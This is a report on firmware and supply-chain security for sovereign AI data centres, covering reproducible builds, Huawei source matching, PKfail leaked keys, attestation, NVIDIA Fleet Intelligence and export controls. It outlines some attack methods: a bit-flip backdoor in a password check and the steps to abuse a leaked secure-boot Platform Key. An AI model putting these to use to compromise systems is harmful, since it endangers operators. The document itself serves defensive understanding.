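- **Closed components.** The image may contain compiled code from another company, which the builder can copy but not recreate.

Developers can remove most of these differences by using a fixed date, removing folder names, sorting the files and recording the exact version of every tool. An independent builder can compare everything except the signature. If a component is closed, two builders can get matching images by including the same binary, but they can't tell from the match how its maker produced that binary.

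A reviewer has to explain every difference that remains between two builds, because even a few changed bytes could be a backdoor. On the x86 processors in most servers, the instruction that jumps to another part of the program if two values are equal begins with the hexadecimal byte 74, and the instruction that jumps if they differ begins with 75. The two bytes differ by one bit, and changing that bit in a password check could make the firmware accept wrong passwords.

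### The Huawei centre's attempts to match source and binary

Britain's Huawei centre spent years trying to show "binary equivalence" between its own build and Huawei's, which allowed differences if someone could explain them. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board, the first attempt failed in 2011 because Huawei's delivery team had been sending only the source for features that British operators had bought. In December 2016, Huawei promised the full code and build environments, and it appears to have supplied the full code since 2017.

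By 2018 the centre had a repeatable build of one product, which connects broadband customers to an operator's network. This was the first product that the centre had matched to its source, but British operators were running a different version. None of them could install the matched version, because it depended on software versions that their networks could not accommodate.

Huawei also supplied builds of three other pilot products, but the centre had not finished validating them by the end of the year. The HCSEC Oversight Board traced the difficulties to how Huawei built its software:

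- Build machines were not clean when a build started, and many contained source files left over from earlier ones.
- Some compilers were out of date and did not always give the same output from the same input. Some changed how they optimised code according to settings on the machine.
- Components with the same version number contained significantly different code.
- The centre could not easily recreate many of Huawei's build environments.

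The centre had described many of these problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings at the time. In 2018 the centre and the NCSC agreed that redesigning the build process would be a better use of effort than continuing to match individual products.

Results had improved by the end of 2019, when the centre had verified eight product builds and was confident that it had inspected those specific products. In its report on that year, the HCSEC Oversight Board still called the matching a "bespoke project", because Huawei's normal build process did not routinely produce matching builds. Huawei provided eight builds that met the requirement in 2020, according to the board, and promised the same for all official releases of carrier products sold in Britain from that December.

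The Huawei case shows that a government can force a supplier to make its source match its binaries, but that this may take most of a decade if the supplier's build process is disorderly. A buyer of AI servers would do better to ask the supplier to reproduce its own release on a clean machine before the contract is signed, because a supplier that can't do this is unlikely to be able to help anyone else do it.

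### India's certificates for almost identical firmware

Strict hash matching created a different problem in India. The country's security requirements for optical network terminators, the boxes that end a fibre connection in a home or office, became mandatory on 1 January 2026. Manufacturers customise these boxes for different customers. Bureaucrats India's *Telecom security rules reset for 2026 with longer certifications, lower fees* reports industry complaints that minor compilation differences gave each variant a different hash, so each needed a separate certificate.

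India's National Centre for Communication Security responded by testing multiple customised variants under a single certification procedure, which cuts the number of test cases almost tenfold.

The change is sensible because testing the same code again over a timestamp wastes laboratory time. But a hash cannot show whether a variant is harmless or has an added backdoor. If a laboratory tests one variant and certifies the others, it needs evidence of exactly how they differ. With reproducible builds, it could get this evidence by compiling each variant from the shared source and a short list of changes. The operator would still need a separate reference value for each binary.

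### What a signature proves, and the PKfail keys

An operator that cannot rebuild its firmware has to rely on the supplier's signature. The signature does not show how the supplier produced the file, and it offers little assurance if other people have the private key.

In July 2024, Binarly's *PKfail* reported that hundreds of products used a secure boot Platform Key that AMI had generated only for testing. AMI gave its customers test keys with the UEFI firmware they adapted, and expected manufacturers to replace the keys. Many did not, even though the keys' certificates contained warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST".

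The private half of one test key had leaked when someone, probably an employee of a firm that designs devices for other brands, put it in a public code repository, in a file with a four-character password. A standard keyboard has 95 characters, so there were at most 95<sup>4</sup>, or about 81 million, possible passwords. A computer that tried a million per second would get through them all in less than a minute and a half.

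An attacker with this private key and access to an affected server could use the following method:

1. Sign a change that adds the attacker's own key exchange key to the server's secure boot settings.
2. Use that key to add another of the attacker's keys to the list of accepted signers.
3. Sign a malicious boot loader, which the server then accepts with secure boot on.

A TPM could still expose this attack, because PCR 7 records the secure boot keys. A verifier could also read the Platform Key in the event log and reject any server with a known test key before an attack took place.

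Binarly found untrusted Platform Keys in more than 10% of the firmware images in its collection, and in 8% of those from the previous four years. It listed almost 900 affected devices and 22 different keys. The affected firmware ranged in date from May 2012 to June 2024.

Owners then uploaded their firmware to a free checking service. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, found untrusted keys in 791 of 10,095 images, or about 7.8%. (Pagani gives 8.5%, apparently by dividing by the number of safe images.) The 791 images included firmware for enterprise servers, medical devices and voting machines. Because the uploads were voluntary, the figure is not a reliable estimate for all devices in use.

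*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) reports that, by May 2025, Binarly had found no affected devices among that year's releases. Older machines remain affected until someone replaces the key. The CERT Coordination Center's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024), last revised in January 2025, lists the manufacturers' responses. Supermicro said that its latest firmware fixed the problem, Fujitsu confirmed that some of its data-centre servers were affected, and Intel said that it no longer supported the affected products. The centre had no statement from Dell, HPE or Lenovo. Microsoft and its partners have released a tool that lets owners replace a test key themselves.

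Boot Guard keys are much harder to replace, because Boot Guard relies on a hash in the processor's fuses and a firmware update cannot simply substitute a new key. A 2023 theft of data from the manufacturer MSI exposed four private Boot Guard keys, which affected 116 MSI devices. Matrosov and Pagani still found leaked Boot Guard keys in firmware released in 2025.

A signature check can also fail even if no signing key has leaked. Google's security team found that AMD processors checked microcode updates using an example key from a NIST publication, so the team could forge updates that the processors accepted. An attacker would first need a high level of access to the machine.

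### Protecting signing keys and withdrawing old releases

Suppliers can keep a private key in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that signs files internally and doesn't release the key. An intruder who breaks into a developer's computer can't copy a key held this way, whereas someone could copy the test key in a public repository. The supplier can also require several employees to approve each signature.

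*Setting Hardware Root-of-Trust from Edge to Cloud, and How to Use it* (Chabaud, 2022) describes this arrangement at Atos, the French company where Chabaud worked. Atos fixes the public key in the silicon of its servers and keeps the private key in an HSM it developed itself. Chabaud argues that the signing step can ensure that someone checks the code at least once, even if a rogue developer has avoided earlier controls. He also notes that the HSM's own firmware needs protection from tampering. An HSM will also sign a backdoored file if the people who approve signatures miss the backdoor.

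Suppliers also need a way to withdraw files that they should not have signed or that have known flaws. Secure boot uses a list of forbidden code for this. In July 2026, ESET's *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot* (2026) identified 11 vulnerable boot loaders that still had valid Microsoft signatures. SC Media's *Old Microsoft-signed UEFI applications can bypass Secure Boot* (2026) explains that Microsoft's signing certificate had expired, but nobody had revoked these files. UEFI firmware normally ignores expiry dates, so the server accepts such a file until its hash is on the forbidden list.

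The list can be out of date. Matrosov and Pagani found that the version on the website of the UEFI Forum, the industry body for UEFI, had for more than six months lacked several hashes that Microsoft's version included. Administrators may also have to revoke old boot loaders manually. In May 2023, Microsoft patched the flaw that the BlackLotus malware exploited, but Eclypsium notes that administrators still had to trigger the revocation themselves.

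Servers now also need new keys to receive revocations. Microsoft's three secure boot certificates from 2011 expire between June and October 2026, according to Hicks (2025) in *Windows Secure Boot UEFI Certificates Expiring June 2026*. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that a Windows device without the replacements starts normally but can't receive new revocations. An operator might therefore not notice the problem. The July 2026 firmware for the DGX B200 adds one of the replacement keys, which is a good reason to install it.

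Replacing a signing key would invalidate the signatures on all older releases at once, but suppliers don't always do it. Matrosov and Pagani (2026) report in *Broken Trust* that they bypassed Supermicro's September 2025 fixes to its BMC update checks and that the company issued further fixes in January 2026. Supermicro kept the same signing keys on the models they examined, so older, vulnerable firmware still has a valid signature, although other changes currently prevent an attacker from reinstalling it.

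### Public logs of released firmware

A supplier can also publish the hash of every release in a transparency log, a public list whose entries it can add to but not change or delete. If servers or verifiers reject firmware that is missing from the log, a thief with the signing key has to publish the malicious firmware's hash before using it, and the supplier can watch the log for releases it did not make. A government can also check whether it has received the same firmware as other customers, which makes it harder for a supplier under pressure to secretly send it a special version.

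These logs normally combine hashes in pairs until a single top hash covers the whole list. The toy rule from measured boot, (7 × left + right) mod 101, can stand in for a real hash function. Suppose four releases have the hashes 12, 31, 45 and 60.

1. The log combines 12 and 31 into 14, and combines 45 and 60 into 72.
2. It combines 14 and 72 into 69, the top hash, which it signs and publishes.
3. To prove that release 45 is in the log, the supplier provides the neighbouring values 60 and 14.
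4. The server combines 45 with 60 to get 72, then 14 with 72 to get 69. This matches the top hash.

An unlogged release with the hash 46 would produce a top hash of 76, so the check would fail. A server needs only two extra values to check a release against a log of four, and 20 for a log of about a million. With a real hash function, nobody could in practice invent neighbouring values that produce the right top hash for an unlogged file.

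A dishonest log operator could show different lists to different customers. Independent witnesses can prevent this by signing each new top hash after they confirm that no earlier entries were changed or removed. A log can't identify a backdoor in an official release, but it preserves evidence of which release contained the backdoor and when the supplier published that release.

### From reviewed source to a reference value

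An operator can combine source review, independent compilation and attestation so that a server's quote leads back to code that people have read.

1. The supplier gives the reviewers and an independent builder the same package of source, build scripts, tool versions and closed binaries. Both record the package's hash.
2. The reviewers examine the source and state that hash in their findings.
3. The independent builder compiles the package on its own machines. A second builder in another organisation repeats the work.
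4. The builders compare their results with the supplier's signed release, without the signature, and explain any remaining difference.
5. They calculate the hashes that a server should report. Startup code measures particular regions of the firmware, so the builders have to hash the same regions instead of the whole file.
6. They sign these reference values and publish them in a log, together with the hash of the source package.
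7. The operator installs the release. Its verifier then checks TPM quotes, or a device's SPDM replies, against the builders' values.

In the toy example, a component with the hash 31 replaced one with the hash 30. If the supplier listed 31 as its new release, an ordinary verifier would accept it. But if the independent builders compiled the reviewed source and still got 30, they would know that the supplier's binary did not match that source. This comparison can expose a backdoor added during the build (case 2), which neither the supplier's signature nor its reference values would reveal.

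The check still depends on accurate measurement at startup, and it would not detect a backdoor that the reviewers missed, because both binaries would contain it. The builders also have to repeat steps 3 to 6 for every release. A good reproducible build makes this mostly automatic, so compilation should take much less time than the review.

Some cloud services already use much of this method for software and virtual firmware. Amazon Web Services publishes the source of the UEFI firmware for its virtual machines that use AMD's SEV-SNP. A customer can compile it, calculate the expected measurement and compare that with the measurement in the processor's signed report. This check covers the virtual machine's firmware but not the firmware of the physical server beneath it.

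Apple uses a public log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle some AI requests from its devices. A user's device sends data only to servers that can prove they are running software listed in the log. Apple publishes the software images for researchers to inspect but releases the source of only some components, so outsiders can't rebuild the whole system.

### Dasharo and the parts that stay closed

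Dasharo, an open firmware distribution from the Polish company 3mdeb, is a useful test of how well the method works on physical machines. It combines coreboot, which sets up the hardware, with an open UEFI program that starts the operating system. An independent builder can read and compile the source code of both.

Until recently, a verifier would have had trouble using the result, because coreboot kept its event log in its own format and the UEFI program left coreboot's entries out of the log it passed to the operating system. 3mdeb's *Improving measured boot and TPM support in Dasharo* describes how the company adopted the industry's standard format and joined the two logs. On a VP4650, a small network computer, a Linux tool could reconstruct PCR 0 from the log only after the change.

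That result shows that the log was consistent with the TPM, but Boot Guard was not active, and software could write to the part of the flash chip that held the firmware. An attacker could therefore have replaced the code that took the first measurements with code that reported the expected hashes.

Boot Guard could prevent this, but the new log did not include the measurements that Boot Guard makes before coreboot starts, so the replayed log might not match the values in the TPM. 3mdeb later reconstructed PCR 0 with Boot Guard enabled, which suggests progress, although Boot Guard may only have been checking signatures on that machine, not making measurements.

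Closed components limit the method further.

| Part | What an independent builder can compile | What usually stays closed |
|---|---|---|
| UEFI firmware based on coreboot | coreboot and the open UEFI program | Intel's setup code, its Boot Guard module and processor microcode |
| BMC firmware based on OpenBMC | The public code, and the server maker's changes if it publishes them | The startup code inside the BMC chip |
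| A chip with Caliptra | Caliptra's firmware and startup code | Most of the chip's other firmware |
| NVIDIA GPU | The kernel module of the driver, which runs on the main processor | The firmware that runs on the GPU |

The builder can include the closed binaries for the main processor in its image, and the final hash will still match. The operator then knows that the server is running the same Intel code as everyone else with that release, which would expose a version altered for one customer, but still doesn't know what the code does. AMD has begun to publish comparable setup code for some of its server processors through a project called openSIL, which could reduce the amount of code that operators can't review.

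For GPUs, the operator has only NVIDIA's reference values and no independent build to compare them with. An agreed laboratory could compile the GPU firmware under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the hashes, so NVIDIA would not have to publish its source. This is much as the Huawei centre checked closed code for British operators. A state would need to negotiate this before buying the servers, and NVIDIA would need to make each monthly release reproducible by the laboratory.

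## Who controls the checks in sovereign AI data centres

A state can own every server in a data centre and still depend on foreign companies to check them. The operator can usually run the verifier itself, but suppliers normally hold the source code that reviewers need, the reference values that the verifier needs, and the private keys that sign firmware and evidence.

### What happens if a supplier withdraws

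The table describes a typical AI server with NVIDIA GPUs.

| Check | What suppliers hold | What the operator can hold | If the suppliers withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checks on firmware | The source code and the private signing keys | Copies of approved releases | Installed firmware still starts, but nobody can sign a repair |
| Secure boot | The server maker's and Microsoft's keys | Its own keys, if it enrols them | The operator can sign its own boot loaders |
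| TPM quote | The TPM maker's certificate-signing key and the firmware's reference values | The verifier and a record of each TPM's key | The check works for installed firmware |
| GPU attestation | NVIDIA's firmware, certificates and reference values | A local verifier and its own policy | The check should work for installed firmware if the operator has saved what it needs |
| Platform certificate | The manufacturer's signing key | The checking program and certificates for repaired machines | The check works for delivered machines |
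| Source-code review | The source code | The reviewers' findings and perhaps a copy of the code | The review ends with the last release received |

A well-prepared data centre would therefore keep running when a supplier withdrew, but it would become more vulnerable once someone found the next serious flaw. An operator with the source code might be able to write a fix, but the chips would reject it without the supplier's signature. Caliptra's second signature does not solve this, because it lets an owner refuse an update but not issue one alone. The operator could only reduce the exposure, for example by isolating the BMCs on a separate network.

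GPU attestation needs the most preparation. An operator that uses Intel's verification service still depends on NVIDIA, because Intel leaves the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's service, which compares it with NVIDIA's reference values. An operator can avoid the online service by running the verifier locally, using a command in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation software. The operator can also write its own policy. NVIDIA's example rejects a GPU if secure boot is off or debugging is on.

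A local verifier still compares the GPU's evidence with NVIDIA's reference values and relies on a certificate that NVIDIA issued. The operator needs saved copies of both in case NVIDIA withdraws access. To test whether the copies are sufficient, the operator could cut the verifier's outside connections for a week, restart some servers, swap a GPU for a spare and see which checks fail. A failure during the test would take a few hours of work to deal with, but could stop the cluster if it first happened during a trade dispute.

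### Indian servers with foreign firmware

India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government research body, designed the Rudra server for the country's supercomputing programme. AMI, an American firmware company, developed the server's UEFI firmware, and the first Rudra servers use Intel processors. The domestic design gives India the board layout, which inspectors need to look for added chips. It doesn't by itself give C-DAC AMI's source code, and the first code to run still depends on Intel.

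C-DAC's control over the firmware depends on its contract with AMI. If C-DAC has the source code and build tools, and signs releases with a key it holds in India, it could repair much of the UEFI firmware without AMI. If AMI delivers a finished binary, C-DAC has about as much control as any other customer.

Netweb, an Indian company that builds AI servers, advertises trusted firmware. The claim could mean that the server checks a signature, that it has a hardware root of trust, or that Netweb knows where the code came from. A buyer should ask Netweb to name the holder of the signing key and provide the reference values, so that a verifier can test the claim.

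Sify, an Indian data-centre and cloud company, advertises TPM 2.0. A customer should ask who checks the TPM's quotes and, if it rents a virtual machine, whether the TPM is physical or virtual.

India's source-code rules for telecom equipment show that the state is willing to demand more than marketing claims from suppliers. A comparable rule for AI servers would have to cover AMI, Intel and NVIDIA as well as the Indian company whose brand is on the server.

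### European projects and rules

Europe has a server maker with more control of its own, but Europe's largest AI machines still use American chips. The French company Eviden was the computing business of Atos, whose control of its own signing keys Chabaud described. JUPITER, the supercomputer at Jülich in Germany that belongs to the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, is an Eviden system with about 24,000 NVIDIA chips that each combine a main processor and a GPU.

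That arrangement can put the keys for some server firmware under European control. However, Chabaud described Atos's general method, not the keys in JUPITER. No European company can sign replacement firmware for an NVIDIA GPU, and HammerHAI in Stuttgart depends on American companies for both the server and the GPUs.

| Project | Main firmware suppliers | What the public evidence establishes |
|---|---|---|
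| C-DAC Rudra | AMI and Intel | Who designed the server and developed its UEFI firmware, but not who can sign a repair |
| Netweb | Netweb and its component suppliers | The company's own claim of trusted firmware |
| Sify | The makers of the servers it operates | An advertised TPM 2.0 |
| HammerHAI | HPE and NVIDIA | The suppliers of the system |
| JUPITER | Eviden and NVIDIA | The suppliers, and a general account of how Atos protected its keys |

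None of these projects appears to publish attestation results or firmware reviews for its physical servers, though they may well run both kinds of check in private. A public summary could give the share of servers that passed, the firmware versions and the number of unexplained failures without exposing any machine's address. Suppliers have disclosed more than these operators, since buyers can read the short reports from the Open Compute Project's S.A.F.E. reviews.

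European buyers have a common set of questions in the Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which the European Commission published in October 2025 for its own purchases of cloud services. The framework scores sovereignty on eight objectives, and supply chain has the largest weight, at 20%. Under that objective, the buyer asks where the main hardware components come from, which country's suppliers wrote the firmware, and whether it has a right to audit the suppliers.

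The framework also has levels from 0 to 4, and a buyer can set a minimum level for each objective. The minimum matters because a provider with no points for its supply chain and full marks for everything else would still score 80%. The highest level allows no critical dependency outside the EU, which, taken literally, rules out any service built on NVIDIA GPUs. The answers to these questions show who controls the firmware, but not whether anyone has tampered with it.

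France's SecNumCloud, a security qualification from the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, focuses more on the cloud provider. To protect customers' data from foreign law, version 3.2 limits shareholders from outside the EU to 24% each and 39% together. It deals with hardware mainly through general duties, such as keeping an inventory, controlling suppliers and installing security updates, and it doesn't require European processors. S3NS, a Thales-controlled company that runs Google's cloud technology, obtained the qualification in December 2025. A French customer can therefore have strong legal protection against foreign demands for its data while the servers still need signed updates from abroad.

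### What NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence reports

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require its own Fleet Intelligence tool for "non-US Neocloud providers", which are companies outside the US that rent out GPUs. NVIDIA described the tool as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

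The requirement is part of an American effort to keep advanced chips out of China. On 15 November, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop customers avoiding export restrictions by using servers remotely in a third country. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smugglers were moving computers with the company's chips.

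Fleet Intelligence began as a service for monitoring the health of GPUs. NVIDIA describes how it works:

1. The operator installs a program, called an agent, on each server with GPUs.
2. The agent collects information about the server and its GPUs and sends it to NVIDIA's cloud service.
3. On Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, the agent also requests signed measurements of the firmware. It sends them to NVIDIA's attestation service.
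4. That service compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values and returns a pass or a fail.
5. The operator sees the results on a dashboard. The integrity checks run daily or whenever the operator requests one.

The agent collects much more than a pass-or-fail result. The list in NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* includes each server's name, public and private network addresses, operating system version and last startup time, along with the serial number and firmware version of each GPU. The agent also reports recurring measurements such as temperature, clock speed and memory use.

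This information helps an operator find failing parts, but it would also help an intruder by showing which servers across a whole country's data centres ran old firmware and how heavily the GPUs were working. A state should assume that an intruder in NVIDIA's cloud, or an American authority with a valid legal order, could obtain it.

NVIDIA (2026) publishes the agent's code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone read, compile and change it. The company says the agent only reads from the system, and reviewers can check that claim and see which data leave the server. They can't inspect everything the agent relies on, because it gets its GPU data through NVIDIA's driver and management software, and the GPU's firmware is closed. NVIDIA also runs the cloud service, so a customer can't independently confirm what happens to the data there.

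NVIDIA's *Architecture* document describes sending data to a remote service as optional, and the agent can write it to local files instead. NVIDIA's November announcement doesn't mention whether a foreign cloud company could meet the new requirement this way. A government could ask in its contract that the detailed measurements stay in the country and only the evidence for an audit leave it.

Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that NVIDIA has not given a start date for the requirement, a list of GPU models or a penalty for refusing. NVIDIA also hasn't said whether it will share the data with BIS other than in audits. The requirement may not apply to a public research centre such as Jülich, but it would probably apply to a private company that rents GPUs to a national AI programme.

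Companies may find it difficult to refuse Fleet Intelligence even without a stated penalty. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American server supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that the export rules were "another hurdle" even for customers who had passed background checks. He said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped it get approval.

### Why location is hard to prove

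NVIDIA hasn't explained how Fleet Intelligence establishes a location, and its list of machine details has no separate entry for location. A public network address suggests which country a server is in, but a smuggler could route traffic from a server in China through a machine in Malaysia, and the signature would still be genuine, as with a relayed TPM quote.

One remedy is to time the reply. A trusted server at a known place sends the GPU a nonce and measures how long the signed answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the greatest possible distance is

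distance = 200 × *t* / 2

where *t* is the round-trip time in milliseconds. If a GPU answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, it is at most 200 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the fastest possible answer from there would take 26 milliseconds. A relay can make the reply later but never earlier.

The calculation assumes that only the GPU can produce the signature. Someone who extracted the GPU's key could answer from a computer near Singapore while the chip ran elsewhere. The result is also less precise if the verifier does not know how long the GPU takes to sign. A signing time of 3 milliseconds would then add 300 kilometres to the possible distance.

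Voltgrid News, citing Tech Times, reports an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such methods of locating GPUs are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not one data centre from its neighbour. A GPU's location also does not show who is using it, which is the question under the new remote-access rule.

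Older GPUs provide weaker evidence. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, but according to NVIDIA's *RPM Installation* guide, it can attest only Blackwell and newer GPUs that are not in confidential computing mode. On a Hopper server, the operator could alter the agent's reports without forging a GPU signature.

### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a GPU the company had designed for the Chinese market to comply with American export rules. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and American specialists' statements that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It asked NVIDIA to explain the risks and provide supporting documents.

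NVIDIA said that its products had no backdoors that would allow remote access or control. Taipei Times (2025) reports that the company also opposed adding any, arguing that backdoors and kill switches (mechanisms for disabling a chip remotely) "would be a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The White House and members of both houses of Congress had proposed location verification for exported chips, but no rule required it at the time.

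The Chinese regulator published no firmware sample or test result that would let others check the allegation. The American proposals showed that some officials wanted a tracking feature, not that the H20 contained one. But outsiders can't confirm NVIDIA's denial either, because the GPU's firmware is closed. A laboratory that both sides accept could provide better evidence about the firmware, though not about altered silicon.

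NVIDIA repeated its denial when it introduced the service that became Fleet Intelligence, saying that its GPUs had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. It also called the service optional. Under the November 2026 requirement, the service is no longer optional for some customers. The requirement doesn't contradict the statement about hardware, since Fleet Intelligence is software that a customer knowingly installs. Fleet Intelligence also isn't a backdoor by the definition used here, because NVIDIA has disclosed it.

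The H20 dispute is also about future firmware. NVIDIA can sign new firmware for its GPUs, so even if today's version has no kill switch, next year's might. Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification on advanced chips. A foreign state has to judge both NVIDIA's intentions and what American law might later require of the company.

### American bans on foreign equipment

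The United States is applying similar reasoning to Chinese suppliers. In August 2026, officials were drafting a ban on Chinese-made devices in data centres, according to a Reuters report cited in *US is drafting a ban on Chinese devices in data centres* (Stan, 2026). The draft followed restrictions on new foreign robots and power inverters. The ban would be hard to enforce because resellers can relabel parts and suppliers can sell through subsidiaries.

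One existing route for such bans is the Covered List of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecom regulator. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) explains the procedure:

1. A national security authority decides that some equipment poses an unacceptable risk.
2. The FCC adds the equipment to the list.
3. The FCC can no longer authorise new models of that equipment. Most electronic devices need this authorisation before anyone can import or sell them in the United States.
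4. A producer can apply for a conditional approval that exempts it from the ban.

Models that the FCC authorised before the change can stay on sale, but any new variant needs its own authorisation. Such a ban therefore does little about equipment already in a data centre.

The FCC used to list particular companies, such as Huawei and ZTE. *The FCC Covered List* (Badgi, 2026) describes how the list expanded to whole categories of foreign technology. On 22 July 2026, the FCC also voted to bar sales of devices that contain key hardware from listed Chinese companies (CNA, *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms*, 2026). That vote extends the restrictions from device makers to parts makers, so a seller has to know what is on the board. Platform certificates could help if the manufacturer's list of parts is accurate.

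Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year, which became law in December 2025, takes an approach closer to verification than to a ban, because contractors have to meet security standards whatever their nationality. It directs the Defense Department to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, including protection against supply-chain tampering, and to apply them through its contracts. It also called for a progress report to Congress by June 2026. The section concentrates on AI models, their code and their training data, so it is not a complete set of rules for server firmware.

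### Exclusion by origin or technical verification

The strongest argument for excluding suppliers by origin is that a government can put lasting pressure on companies subject to its laws. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations to support intelligence work. A supplier under such pressure has the source code, the signing keys and a legitimate reason to send new firmware every month. It could pass years of reviews and then send a backdoor in an urgent patch.

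Britain's experience with Huawei partly supports this argument, because ten years of review brought no lasting assurance about the company's engineering. But the NCSC didn't attribute the flaws to the Chinese state, so the case is better evidence of how hard verification is than of deliberate backdoors.

Crypto AG is stronger evidence that governments corrupt suppliers. American and West German intelligence services secretly bought this Swiss maker of encryption machines in 1970 and sold weakened machines to foreign governments for decades. Customers who chose the company because Switzerland was neutral were deceived by its apparent origin. The case also weakens the argument for excluding suppliers by nationality, because a company's nationality doesn't reveal who controls it.

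Technical verification can find a problem regardless of who caused it. A ban on Chinese equipment would not have prevented the SolarWinds attack, which compromised an American supplier, or the PKfail case, in which the leaked key came from American firmware. The supply chain for a single AI server also crosses several countries, so a ban on equipment from one country leaves many other places where an attacker could intervene.

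Excluding foreign suppliers is also more practical for the United States than for most other countries. American buyers can replace many Chinese products with domestic or allied ones. A European or Indian government that excluded every foreign supplier would lose NVIDIA, Intel and AMI, and would have no comparable AI server. For such a government, verification is often the only way to reduce a risk it can't avoid.

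A simple calculation helps to show where the two cases conflict. Let *p* be the chance that a supplier's firmware contains a deliberate backdoor, and *d* the chance that the buyer's checks would find it. The chance of an undetected backdoor is

risk = *p* × (1 − *d*)

The figures below are invented.

| Supplier | *p* | *d* | Undetected backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distrusted, with no effective review | 10% | 0% | 10% |
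| Distrusted, with source access and reproducible builds | 10% | 60% | 4% |
| Trusted, with mostly closed firmware | 2% | 10% | 1.8% |
| Trusted, with source access and reproducible builds | 2% | 60% | 0.8% |

With these numbers, the buyer is safer with the trusted supplier's closed firmware than with the distrusted supplier's open code. The checks would have to find 82% of backdoors for the two to be equally safe. But if the distrusted supplier's *p* were 4% instead of 10%, its reviewed firmware would carry a risk of 1.6%, slightly less than the trusted supplier's closed firmware. People who favour exclusion usually believe that *p* differs greatly between countries, while those who favour verification believe that *d* can be high.

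The public evidence on *d* is limited. The chip inspectors had the original design files, the NIST trial used simple mismatches, and nobody knows whether the Huawei code that British reviewers examined contained any backdoors. A government could get a better estimate by testing human reviewers on planted backdoors, as a buyer can test an AI tool.

No comparable experiment can measure *p*. Known cases are a biased sample, because a supplier that cooperated secretly with its government would try hardest to avoid discovery. Crypto AG's owners, for example, kept their secret from the public until 2020. Governments may have better evidence from their intelligence services, but they rarely publish it. A buyer outside those governments has to decide how much weight to give a warning it can't check, such as Bloomberg's account of the Supermicro boards or China's allegation about the H20.
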